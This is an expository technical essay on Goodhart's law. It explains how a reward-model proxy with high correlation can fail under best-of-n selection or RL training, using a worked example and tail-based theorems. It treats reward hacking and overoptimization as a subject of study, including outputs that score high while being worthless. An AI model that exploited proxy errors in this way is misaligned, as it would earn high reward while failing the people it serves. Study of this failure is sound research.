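# Why a proxy that correlates highly with the true objective can still fail catastrophically under optimization

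## What a correlation measures and what optimization selects

In machine learning, a proxy is a score that stands in for something harder to measure. A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers cannot have people check every answer, so it trains a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then tunes the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Universities also use a proxy when they judge scientists by citation counts. The standard warning about this practice is Goodhart's law, usually given in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces that version to a 1975 paper on monetary policy.

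Goodhart's law leaves open how good the measure was to begin with. People usually justify a proxy with an average, such as its correlation with the true objective, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, or its error on a test set. A proxy can do very well on all of these and still, under enough optimization, lead to worse results than no optimization.

### Averages over the base distribution

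Write R for the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is by the standard that matters, and S for its proxy score. The error is S − R. True value is usually unobserved, which is why anyone bothers with S. The Pearson correlation between the two is

ρ = Cov(R, S) / √(Var(R) · Var(S)).

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when S is an increasing linear function of R. The covariance and both variances are averages, so they depend on a probability distribution over the available options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, therefore fix this distribution before defining the correlation. Under a different distribution, the correlation between the same two functions can change and even reverse sign.

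In practice, the distribution is whatever existed before optimization began. For a language model, this base distribution is the set of answers the model already gives, with their probabilities. For an agent that acts over time, it is the behavior of some base policy, a rule for choosing actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In one of their cases, a traffic simulator, the true objective is short total commute time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. In situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, the definition lets the proxy and true reward differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this a strength because real proxies do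 differ widely from the true reward in some situations.

The proxy in most of the language-model work is a reward model, which learns from preference judgments to score another model's outputs. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are their scores. This probability depends only on the difference S₁ − S₂, so adding 50 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility and recommends checking accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behavior.

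Ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score, is also an average. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The responses come from 20 models and from human writers. That pool is sensible for comparing reward models, but it differs from the responses a particular chatbot will produce while someone optimizes it.

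### Two ways of leaving the base distribution

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the base model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot return an output that the base model would never produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's initial probability and the number of draws. Researchers do use large n in practice. In a post on the mathematics of the method, the AI company OpenAI reported that the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, its web-browsing question answerer, beat the version it had trained by reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each prompt for its scaling experiments.

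Policy training changes the model instead, adjusting its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The usual objective rewards a high score and penalizes distance from the base policy:

maximize E[S] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the base policy, π is the new one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y that the new policy produces, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so more optimization pressure. The exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βS) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one; real training only approximates it. Practitioners often call the divergence a "KL distance", although it is not a true distance. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they use the term to mean how far optimization has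 moved the model. Some training omits the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, drops it because such models move far from their starting point anyway, and also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer.

KL puts best-of-n and policy training on a common scale. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Many papers treated this as an exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, the best-of-n policy can do no more than put all its probability on the good output, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows forever.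 The formula comes close to the truth when n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is often a fair description of long text.

Because the KL grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs a very large n to apply strong optimization pressure. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same KL. OpenAI also found that when the KL is small, best-of-n achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning.

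How far a policy has moved does not settle whether true value went up or down. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what both methods do to any bounded property of the outputs. Their own interest was a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but the algebra is general. With true value as the property, the changes from the base level are

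- policy training: Cov(R, e^(βS)) / E[e^(βS)]
- best-of-n: n · Cov(R, U^(n−1))

with every average over the base distribution. U is the score's quantile, the share of base outputs that score no higher.

These two lines explain much of why a proxy that correlates highly with true value can still lead to a bad outcome. For small β, the first is approximately β · Cov(R, S), which is the covariance in the numerator of the Pearson formula. A positive correlation therefore guarantees that the first small step of training raises true value. For n = 2, the second line is 2 · Cov(R, U), so the benefit of best-of-2 depends only on how well the proxy's ranks track true value across the whole distribution. At n = 1,000, the weight is U^999, which is about 0.00004 for an output at the 99th percentile of scores and about 0.37 for one at the 99.9th. The benefit then depends on how true value covaries with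 a function that is almost zero except at the extreme top, and the ordinary correlation barely constrains that covariance.

### Where best-of-n looks

An equivalent formula makes the same point easier to picture. Let Q(u) be the average true value of base outputs whose score sits at quantile u, so that Q(0.5) describes outputs with a middling score and Q(0.999) those near the top. If V(n) is the expected true value of the best-of-n output, then

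V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts its audit of reward models from this identity. To prove it, suppose the first draw has quantile u. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all land below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, which gives the factor n. The earlier *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantile set-up and compares the effect to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who has overestimated the prize.

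Best-of-n therefore depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale changes nothing. The weight n·u^(n−1) also concentrates quickly near u = 1 as n grows. The share of the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 percent for a single random draw. At n = 64 it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47, so nearly half of the outcome depends on the top 1 percent of scores.

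The converse is just as important for anyone testing a proxy. Take two proxies whose Q curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction d of scores. Gui and colleagues show that their best-of-n results can differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · n·d,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible true values. If d is one in a thousand, then best-of-10 cannot reveal a difference larger than 1 percent of the range. At n = 100 the limit is still under 10 percent. It reaches 63 percent at n = 1,000. A defect in the top fraction d stays nearly invisible until n is around 1/d, and a team that has tested only up to best-of-100 has learned little about best-of-10,000.

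### A defect in one output in a thousand

Suppose the true value R is uniform on [0, 1] and the proxy score S equals R, except in one output in 1,000 that is defective. A defective output has a true value of 0 but a score of 1.1, which is higher than any sound output can get. An example could be a summary that contains nothing true but uses every phrase that human raters like.

The correlation takes five averages. A defective output contributes nothing to any average containing R, since its R is 0.

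- E[R] = 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995
- E[R²] = 0.999 × 1/3 = 0.3330
- E[S] = 0.4995 + 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.5006
- E[S²] = 0.3330 + 0.001 × 1.21 = 0.33421
- E[RS] = 0.3330

So Var(R) = 0.3330 − 0.4995² = 0.08350, Var(S) = 0.33421 − 0.5006² = 0.08361, and Cov(R, S) = 0.3330 − 0.4995 × 0.5006 = 0.08295. The correlation is 0.08295 / √(0.08350 × 0.08361) ≈ 0.993.

Ranking accuracy looks even better. The proxy misranks a random pair only when exactly one of the two outputs is defective, which has a probability of 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, so it ranks 99.8 percent of pairs correctly. It would correctly pick the best of four random outputs 99.6 percent of the time. A tester who checked 500 random outputs by hand would have a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding no defective ones, and would then report a correlation of exactly 1.

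Now apply best-of-n. If any of the n draws is defective, it wins, and the result is worth 0. With probability 0.999ⁿ none is, and then the proxy picks the truly best of n uniform draws, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Therefore

V(n) = 0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

The quantile identity gives the same product when we integrate Q(u) against n·u^(n−1), with Q(u) = u/0.999 up to u = 0.999 and Q(u) = 0 above it.

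| n | Chance of no defective draw | Average best of n sound draws | Expected true value | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 1.10 |

True value peaks at n = 31. An extra draw helps as long as the gain from picking a slightly better non-defective output outweighs the added risk of drawing a defective one, and the two balance when (n + 1)² is about 1,000. After that, true value falls while the proxy score in the last column keeps rising, even as the system becomes worthless. Researchers call this overoptimization.

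Training a policy on the same proxy also eventually produces mostly defective outputs. With the exact weights e^(βS), expected true value peaks at about 0.88 when β is near 12, and by β ≈ 34 half of the probability is on defective outputs. Total failure doesn't require an enormous departure from the base policy. A policy that produces only defective outputs, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, has a KL of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is less than the 10 nats OpenAI reached in training with true value still rising.

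The correlation barely reflects this failure because it weights each error by how often the base distribution produces it. An error of 1.1 on one output in 1,000 adds only 0.00121 to the mean squared error, while the variance of the true value is 0.0835. El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose computing the correlation again among only the top-scoring options. In this example, the correlation within the top 1 percent of scores is about −0.996. This case fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds.

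Correlation can also be much lower without making optimization any worse. Raising the score of the defective outputs from 1.1 to 11 lowers the correlation from 0.993 to 0.61, but it doesn't change the best-of-n result for any n, because the order of the scores stays the same. The proxy S = R²⁰ ranks every output correctly, but its correlation with true value is only about 0.50 because it gives nearly every output a score close to zero. Best-of-n with this proxy still keeps improving as n grows.

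The example was constructed to be the worst case that the bound from Gui and colleagues allows, with the defect at the very top of the scores and as bad as possible. Whether real proxies have a similar defect is an empirical question, and a correlation of 0.993 is no evidence either way.

### What "catastrophic" means

A fall in true value from 0.94 to 0.90 is a different problem from a fall to zero, and researchers set different thresholds for serious failure. Khalaf and colleagues call it reward hacking as soon as true value drops below its peak while the proxy score and the KL keep rising. In the example, this happens at n = 32, when the system is still almost twice as good as a random draw. Most authors use stronger terms only for worse failures.

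In one sense of the word, a failure is catastrophic when the gains from optimization vanish, even if the result is no worse than the starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses its title phrase for policies that earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but have no more true value than the base model. The example passes through the point where its gains vanish at about n = 692.

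Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. They reason that the designer might then have done better to leave the system alone. Under this definition, the example is a success at n = 600 and a failure from n = 693 on.

Losses can also grow without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case, which they call infinite Goodhart, where expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. This requires a true value with no lower limit, so it cannot happen in the example, where nothing is worth less than 0. They also define a weak form, in which the correlation among top-scoring options goes to zero, and a strong form, in which it turns negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses these labels differently. There, strong means that the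 expected true value itself falls as the proxy rises, and weak means that it stays short of its maximum.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call performance catastrophic when it falls below a stated safety threshold. They place this threshold between two reference points. The upper one is the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower one is roughly what results when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to those wishes. An agent that deliberately minimized true value could in principle do far worse, but the definition does not require this. With a threshold of 0.2, the worked example becomes catastrophic at around n = 1,600.

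A proof that optimization cannot push true value below the base level therefore rules out the kind of failure Laidlaw and colleagues describe, but not the kind Kwa and colleagues describe, in which the gains in true value vanish. Proving that those gains vanish does not prove that optimization causes harm.

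## Theory: proxies whose error is unrelated to the true value

In the example with one defective output in a thousand, the error depended on true value, since every large error belonged to a worthless output. The simplest theory assumes that no such link exists. Write

S = R + X,

where X is the error, and suppose that X is statistically independent of R. Knowing how good an output is then gives no hint of how far the proxy will misjudge it. A rater whose mood shifts scores up or down at random makes errors of roughly this kind. Real proxies often violate the assumption, but it makes exact results possible, and it shows how much can go wrong through chance alone.

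Independence makes the covariance of R and X zero, so Cov(R, S) = Var(R) and Var(S) = Var(R) + Var(X). Let ε² be the error variance divided by the true-value variance. Then

ρ = Var(R) / √(Var(R) · Var(R) · (1 + ε²)) = 1/√(1 + ε²),

and in the other direction ε = √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 means that the error's standard deviation is 48 percent of the true value's. At 0.99 it is 14 percent. Nothing about the error enters the formula except its variance. An error that is always moderate can have the same variance as one that is usually negligible and occasionally enormous, and the two then give the same correlation.

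Independence also limits the damage. The technical post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that keeping only the outputs that score above some threshold t gives an average true value at least as high as picking at random. For any fixed error x, the outputs that pass are those with true value R ≥ t − x, and discarding the lower part of a distribution cannot reduce its mean. This holds for every x, so it holds for any mixture of errors. It also holds for best-of-n, which always gives more weight to higher scores. In this model, optimization therefore never does harm in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense of making the result worse than the base policy, though its gains can still disappear.

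If a policy's weights are exactly e^(βS), an independent error X cancels out. The average of e^(βX) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the change in true value, so the policy does exactly as well as one trained on R itself with the same β. This requires the average to be finite. If X has a heavy upper tail, the average is infinite, and separate theorems about the KL penalty cover that case.

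### Why the top score rarely belongs to the best output

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) points out that for almost any two correlated quantities, the case that ranks highest on one usually doesn't rank highest on the other. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is around 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The players with the fastest tennis serves on record weren't the best players of their time. Lewis argues that this pattern doesn't require a hidden cost, such as a loss of agility in very tall players, though there may sometimes be one. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities usually fills a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point is not its highest.

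In his toy model, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. For every ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, a few hundred are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will probably be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the few hundred will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore probably in the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though average wealth always rises with intelligence.

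A proxy score works in the same way, with true value and error as the two ingredients. The output with the highest score usually owes part of it to a lucky error, and some output with a lower score is usually better. When R and X are both normal, the expected true value at a given score is

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + ρ² · (s − E[S]).

With ρ = 0.9, an output that scores 3 points above average is only 2.43 points better than average. The other 0.57 is error. This is regression to the mean. If each quantity is in units of its own standard deviation, the factor is ρ instead of ρ², so at a correlation of 0.5 an output four standard deviations up in score is two up in true value. (Lewis gives this example for an R-square of 0.5, but the numbers are right for a correlation of 0.5.)

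Expected true value rises at a constant rate as the score rises, although the gap between them also keeps growing. Under best-of-n, expected true value is ρ times what a perfect proxy would achieve. With 1,000 draws, the output chosen by a perfect proxy is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 2.92 for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and 1.62 for one with a correlation of 0.5. A perfect proxy could match that last result with about 12 draws. Even with a weak proxy, though, more draws never lower expected true value. Lewis draws a similar practical conclusion about choosing charities. The charity with the highest estimate is probably not the very best one, but it remains the best bet because nobody knows which other charity is.

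### Correlation among the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study which errors lead to their weak Goodhart's law and which lead to their strong one as the selected top fraction α of proxy scores shrinks. In the weak law, the proxy and the true value have zero correlation within that fraction, so stricter selection is useless. In the strong law, the correlation is negative, so stricter selection lowers the true value.

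Within the top group, R and X are no longer independent. A comment under the original forum version of *Why the tails come apart* explains the effect, known as Berkson's paradox, with school test scores. Math and verbal scores go together in the population at large. At any one school they tend to be negatively correlated, because the school takes students with similar totals, and a student who is weaker in one subject must be stronger in the other. In the same way, a mediocre output needs a large error to get a high score. Within the top group,

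Cov(R, S) = Var(R) + Cov(R, X),

where the first term is positive and the second is negative. The shape of the error distribution decides which is larger.

Suppose the cutoff is a score of m. An output of true value r passes only if its error is at least m − r, so a better output can pass with a smaller error. Among the outputs that pass, the sign of the correlation between score and true value depends on whether better or worse outputs tend to score further above the cutoff.

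When errors are normal, an output that needs a larger error to reach the cutoff typically clears it by less. Good outputs need smaller errors, so they typically clear the cutoff by more than bad ones, and the correlation between score and true value stays positive. It fades because the surviving scores crowd together just above the cutoff while the spread of true value at any given score stays the same. When R is also normal, the correlation for very small α is roughly 1/(ε·√(2 ln(1/α))), which falls extremely slowly. Expected true value keeps rising throughout, as the regression formula shows, so the weak law here means only that the score is poor at ranking outputs that are all very good.

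*Exponential errors.* The exponential distribution is memoryless, so an error that exceeds a given level exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high that level is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine exponential errors with a true value that is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the proxy cutoff is above 1, every output needs a positive error to pass, and those that pass exceed the cutoff by the same average amount whatever their true value. Among these outputs, the correlation between proxy and true value is therefore exactly zero, and raising the cutoff further doesn't change the expected true value. With an overall correlation of 0.9, this happens once selection is down to the top 14 percent, and expected true value stays at 0.86. With an overall correlation of 0.99, it happens at the top 4 percent, and expected true value stays at 0.96. A random output has an expected true value of 0.5.

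*Power-law errors.* If the density of the error is proportional to x^(−b), with b above 3 so that the variance is finite, an error that exceeds x does so by x/(b − 2) on average, which grows with x. With b = 4 and a cutoff of 10, a worthless output (true value 0) needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 15 on average. A perfect output (true value 1) needs an error of at least 9, and those that pass score 14.5 on average. Among the outputs that pass, a higher score now indicates a lower true value, which is the strong law.

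El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that even as the overall correlation between the proxy and the true value approaches 1, the correlation within a suitably small top group can come close to −1/2. In one of their examples, with b = 3.5 and an overall correlation above 0.99, expected true value rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply and returns to the average of unselected outputs.

Heavy tails in the error are only a problem when they are heavier than those of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider the case where the error and true value both follow power laws. If true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scores goes to 1, because extreme scores then come mostly from extremely good outputs. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation still turns negative, but this can take very strict selection, around the top one in 4 million options in their example.

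### How selective to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from these results, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), which equals ε, can be counterproductive when the error is thick-tailed. For example, if the true value is spread evenly over an interval, the best 10 percent of outputs differ in true value by at most a tenth of the interval. Once the selected fraction is so small that these differences are about the size of a typical error, further selection mostly selects for error.

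The limit is very different for normal errors, where the correlation among top scores persists as long as the selected fraction is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)).

| Overall correlation | Smallest fraction, thick-tailed error | Smallest fraction, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% (the paper prints 49%) | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | no practical limit |

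Two proxies that both have a correlation of 0.99 differ by a factor of about 7 billion in how selective a user can be. Even at the limit of 2 in 100 billion, the correlation within the selected group is about 0.7. The two columns are much closer at a correlation of 0.9, so the shape of the error matters most for proxies with very high correlations.

The thick-tail column is strict. Selecting the top 14 percent corresponds roughly to best-of-7, and selecting the top 1 percent to best-of-100. The latter would require a correlation that hardly any real proxy has. But the rule is a heuristic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether it is robust, and they note that nobody can compute the correlation without knowing the true value. In their example with two power laws, failure starts far later than the rule suggests.

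### Conditioning on a very high score

Kwa and colleagues study the same kind of selection, but they track the average true value instead of a correlation. They examine how E[R | S ≥ t], the average true value among outputs that score at least t, behaves as t goes to infinity. They prove one theorem for heavy-tailed errors and one for light-tailed errors, both assuming that R and X are independent.

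For heavy-tailed errors, the average true value returns to E[R], its value with no selection at all. This is what they call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem has three conditions:

- R has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) goes to 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is huge, the reason is almost always that one of them is huge. Power laws and the log-normal distribution qualify.
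- The upper tail of R is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, t^p · P(R > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

The proof compares the ways an output could reach a huge score t. Its true value could be close to t, but the third condition makes this much rarer than an error of that size. Its true value and error could both be fairly large, but that takes two unlikely events at once, and subexponential errors make a single enormous error far more likely. Very bad outputs are rare and need an even larger error. Most outputs that reach t are therefore ordinary ones with an enormous error. The probability of such an error falls so slowly with its size that a better output is hardly more likely to reach t. If P(X > x) falls like x^(−3), an output whose true value is one unit higher is only 3 percent more likely to reach a score of 100. The outputs that reach a huge score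 therefore have nearly the same mix of true values as all outputs.

For light-tailed errors, the average true value grows without limit. Here R needs a finite mean and no upper bound, and X must satisfy

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0,

so that each further unit of error becomes rarer and rarer relative to the last. Normal errors satisfy this. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10. For the proof, pick any level c and compare outputs worth less than c with outputs worth more than c + 1. The better outputs need at least one unit less error to reach t, and as t rises this advantage becomes overwhelming. Nearly all the outputs that pass are therefore worth at least c, and c can be as large as one likes. How thin the tail of R is makes no difference, as long as it never ends.

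Neither theorem covers exponential errors. They are not heavy-tailed, and they fail the light-tail condition because its ratio stays constant instead of going to zero.

Both theorems describe a limit that a real optimizer may never get near, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials for each setting. True value had a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between the proxy and true value. With normal errors, true value rose over the whole range. They also tried log-normal errors and errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. In five of the six combinations tested, true value rose and then began to fall at an n of about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where true value was also heavy-tailed, the peak came much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is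 so heavy that its variance is infinite and no correlation exists, true value never rose clearly above its starting level.

### Three outcomes when true value is bounded

In many applications true value has a maximum. An answer to a math problem, for example, can't be better than correct. Gui and colleagues prove a result for this case that also covers exponential tails. They assume that R lies between r_min and r_max, can come arbitrarily close to r_max, and is independent of the error. Everything then depends on one property of the error's density p, the rate at which its logarithm falls far out in the tail:

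λ = lim −(d/dx) log p(x) as x → ∞.

At extreme scores, the expected true value approaches

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)].

The formula comes from comparing two explanations of the same extreme score, that the output is one unit better or that its error is one unit larger. Far out in the tail, the first is e^λ times as likely as the second, before accounting for how common each kind of output is. Conditioning on an extreme score therefore multiplies the ordinary probability of each true value r by e^(λr).

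| Error | λ | Expected true value at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the maximum, r_max |
| Laplace (a two-sided exponential) with scale b | 1/b | a plateau between the mean and the maximum |
| Student's t, power law, log-normal | 0 | the ordinary mean, E[R] |

The height of the Laplace plateau depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true value. Suppose half of all answers are right (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0). With a Laplace error and a correlation of 0.5, 1/b is 1.63, and about 84 percent of the answers with extreme scores are right. With a correlation of 0.9, 99.7 percent are right. With power-law errors, the share returns to 50 percent at either correlation.

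The theorem also limits what can happen in a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve, where the true value is uniform and the error is log-normal. Their numerical calculations, which they warned might be unreliable, suggested that expected true value rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before. Any such second rise must end, because log-normal errors have λ = 0 and, under the theorem, true value must then eventually return to its mean.

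If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward, then expected true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of R. Normal and Laplace errors both have this property. Gui and colleagues prove that for any error without it, some true value with two possible levels will make expected true value fall as the score rises over some range. Heavy-tailed errors all lack the property, so none of them is safe for every distribution of true value.

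The three outcomes arrive at different speeds. With normal errors, best-of-n approaches the maximum slowly. If true value is uniform, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(ln n) for large n, so going from 1,000 draws to a million removes only about 29 percent of it. With Laplace errors, best-of-n gets close to the plateau quickly, and more draws then add almost nothing. With power-law errors, where P(X > x) falls like x^(−ν), the gain over random selection eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). A heavier tail means a smaller ν, so the gain disappears faster.

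### What correlation changes

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data in 162 settings, combining three distributions of true value (uniform, two-valued and normal) with nine kinds of error and six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. Eight kinds of error were independent of the true value: normal, Laplace, and Student's t with 30, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail. The ninth grew with the size of the true value, so it falls outside this model. For each setting, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 outputs and counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

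With a uniform true value, the case that fits the theorem best, the results were as predicted. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a downturn, while the four heaviest-tailed errors, with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, produced one at all six correlations. The error with 10 degrees of freedom was borderline. With 30 degrees of freedom (ν = 30), true value was still rising at n = 512, although theory guarantees that it eventually falls. The fall comes late because the factor n^(−1/ν) shrinks slowly when ν is large. At n = 512 it is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. Because the data were generated from the model itself, the test can't show that real proxies behave this way, but it does show that the failure can appear with a few hundred draws or fewer, well within the range that people use.

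Gui and colleagues counted fewer downturns when the true value was normally distributed, and so had no upper limit, than when it was uniformly distributed (17 in 54 settings, compared with 24). The theorem for bounded true value doesn't cover the normal case, but the heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues does, and it implies that true value eventually returns to its mean here too.

Gui and colleagues conclude that the tail determines whether failure is possible and correlation determines where it appears. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true value from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the fall between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. The better proxy therefore delayed the failure and made it less severe within the range tested, but did not prevent it.

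The tail also affects the timing, and in these results its effect was larger. At the same correlation of 0.95, raising the degrees of freedom from 2.5 to 6 moved the peak from 32 to 128 and shrank the fall to 0.02. For weak proxies, correlation may hardly affect the timing. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for answers that are equally likely to be right or wrong, using errors with 3 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors lowers the correlation from 0.28 to 0.10, but the best n is 11 in both cases. The larger errors mainly reduce the gain at the peak.

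These results also suggest that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is too cautious, at least for errors like these. At a correlation of 0.95, a user following the rule could select no less than the top third, or roughly best-of-3, but the simulated peak came at n = 32 even with the heaviest tail. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a fraction above 1, which would rule out any selection, but best-of-12 gave the best result in the simulation.

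A heavy tail can matter even if only a tiny share of errors come from it. Gui and colleagues consider a proxy whose errors are normal except for a small fraction η, which come from a power-law distribution. However small η is, λ is zero, because almost every output with a sufficiently extreme score has one of the rare errors. The true value therefore returns to its mean instead of reaching its maximum. As with a defect confined to the top scores, this proxy is hard to distinguish from one with only normal errors as long as n is far below 1/η. If the rare errors have the same variance as the others, the correlation is also the same.

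## Theory: proxies whose error depends on the true value

For most real proxies, the error is unlikely to be independent of the true value. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar situations, and it then fails in particular kinds of situation. Smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but a system that maximizes smiling faces could fill the world with pictures of them. An expert can usually judge a research proposal by reading it, unless the proposal is an extremely skillful piece of manipulation. Some kinds of output produce such errors far more often than others, and bad outputs may well produce them most often.

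Kwa and colleagues agree that independence is a strong assumption and defend it as a toy model. Some features of a plan raise its rating because they make the plan better. Others, such as an optimistic tone or sophisticated vocabulary, raise the rating without improving the plan, and the two sets of features have no obvious connection. Kwa and colleagues also assumed independence because earlier work had already shown that optimizing for one goal can be bad for another, and they wanted to know whether optimization could fail without such a conflict. They consider failures that involve a conflict more important overall.

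El-Mhamdi and Hoang also doubt that the error is independent of the true value for deployed algorithms. A proxy such as performance on a fixed test may never take extreme values, while the real consequences of deploying an algorithm can be extreme. The error is the proxy score minus the true value, so in that case the largest positive errors belong to the algorithms with the worst consequences. The harm from optimization may therefore depend on whether extremely bad consequences are more common than extremely good ones, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this argument speculative.

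Manheim and Garrabrant class independent errors as regressional Goodhart and a proxy that breaks down in extreme conditions as extremal Goodhart. Knowing the distribution of errors on ordinary outputs is enough, in principle, to work out how much selection would help in the regressional case, but not in the extremal case. When errors depend on the true value, selection is also no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as random choice.

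### Errors that favor the worst outputs

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited even if the error looks innocent at every level of true value. In their construction, true value R is never positive, and −R follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A random output is therefore worth −1 on average, and very bad outputs are rare. At every true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance ε², so the correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), just as with independent errors, and can be as close to 1 as one likes. Only the shape of the error varies. For an output of true value r, the chance that the error exceeds a large number x falls in proportion to

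x^(−(3 + 1/(1 − r))).

The exponent's magnitude is 4 for the best outputs (r = 0) and approaches 3 as r falls, so worse outputs have slightly heavier tails. At high enough scores, this small difference outweighs the rarity of bad outputs. As m increases, the average true value of outputs that score above m falls without limit, roughly like −√(ln m).

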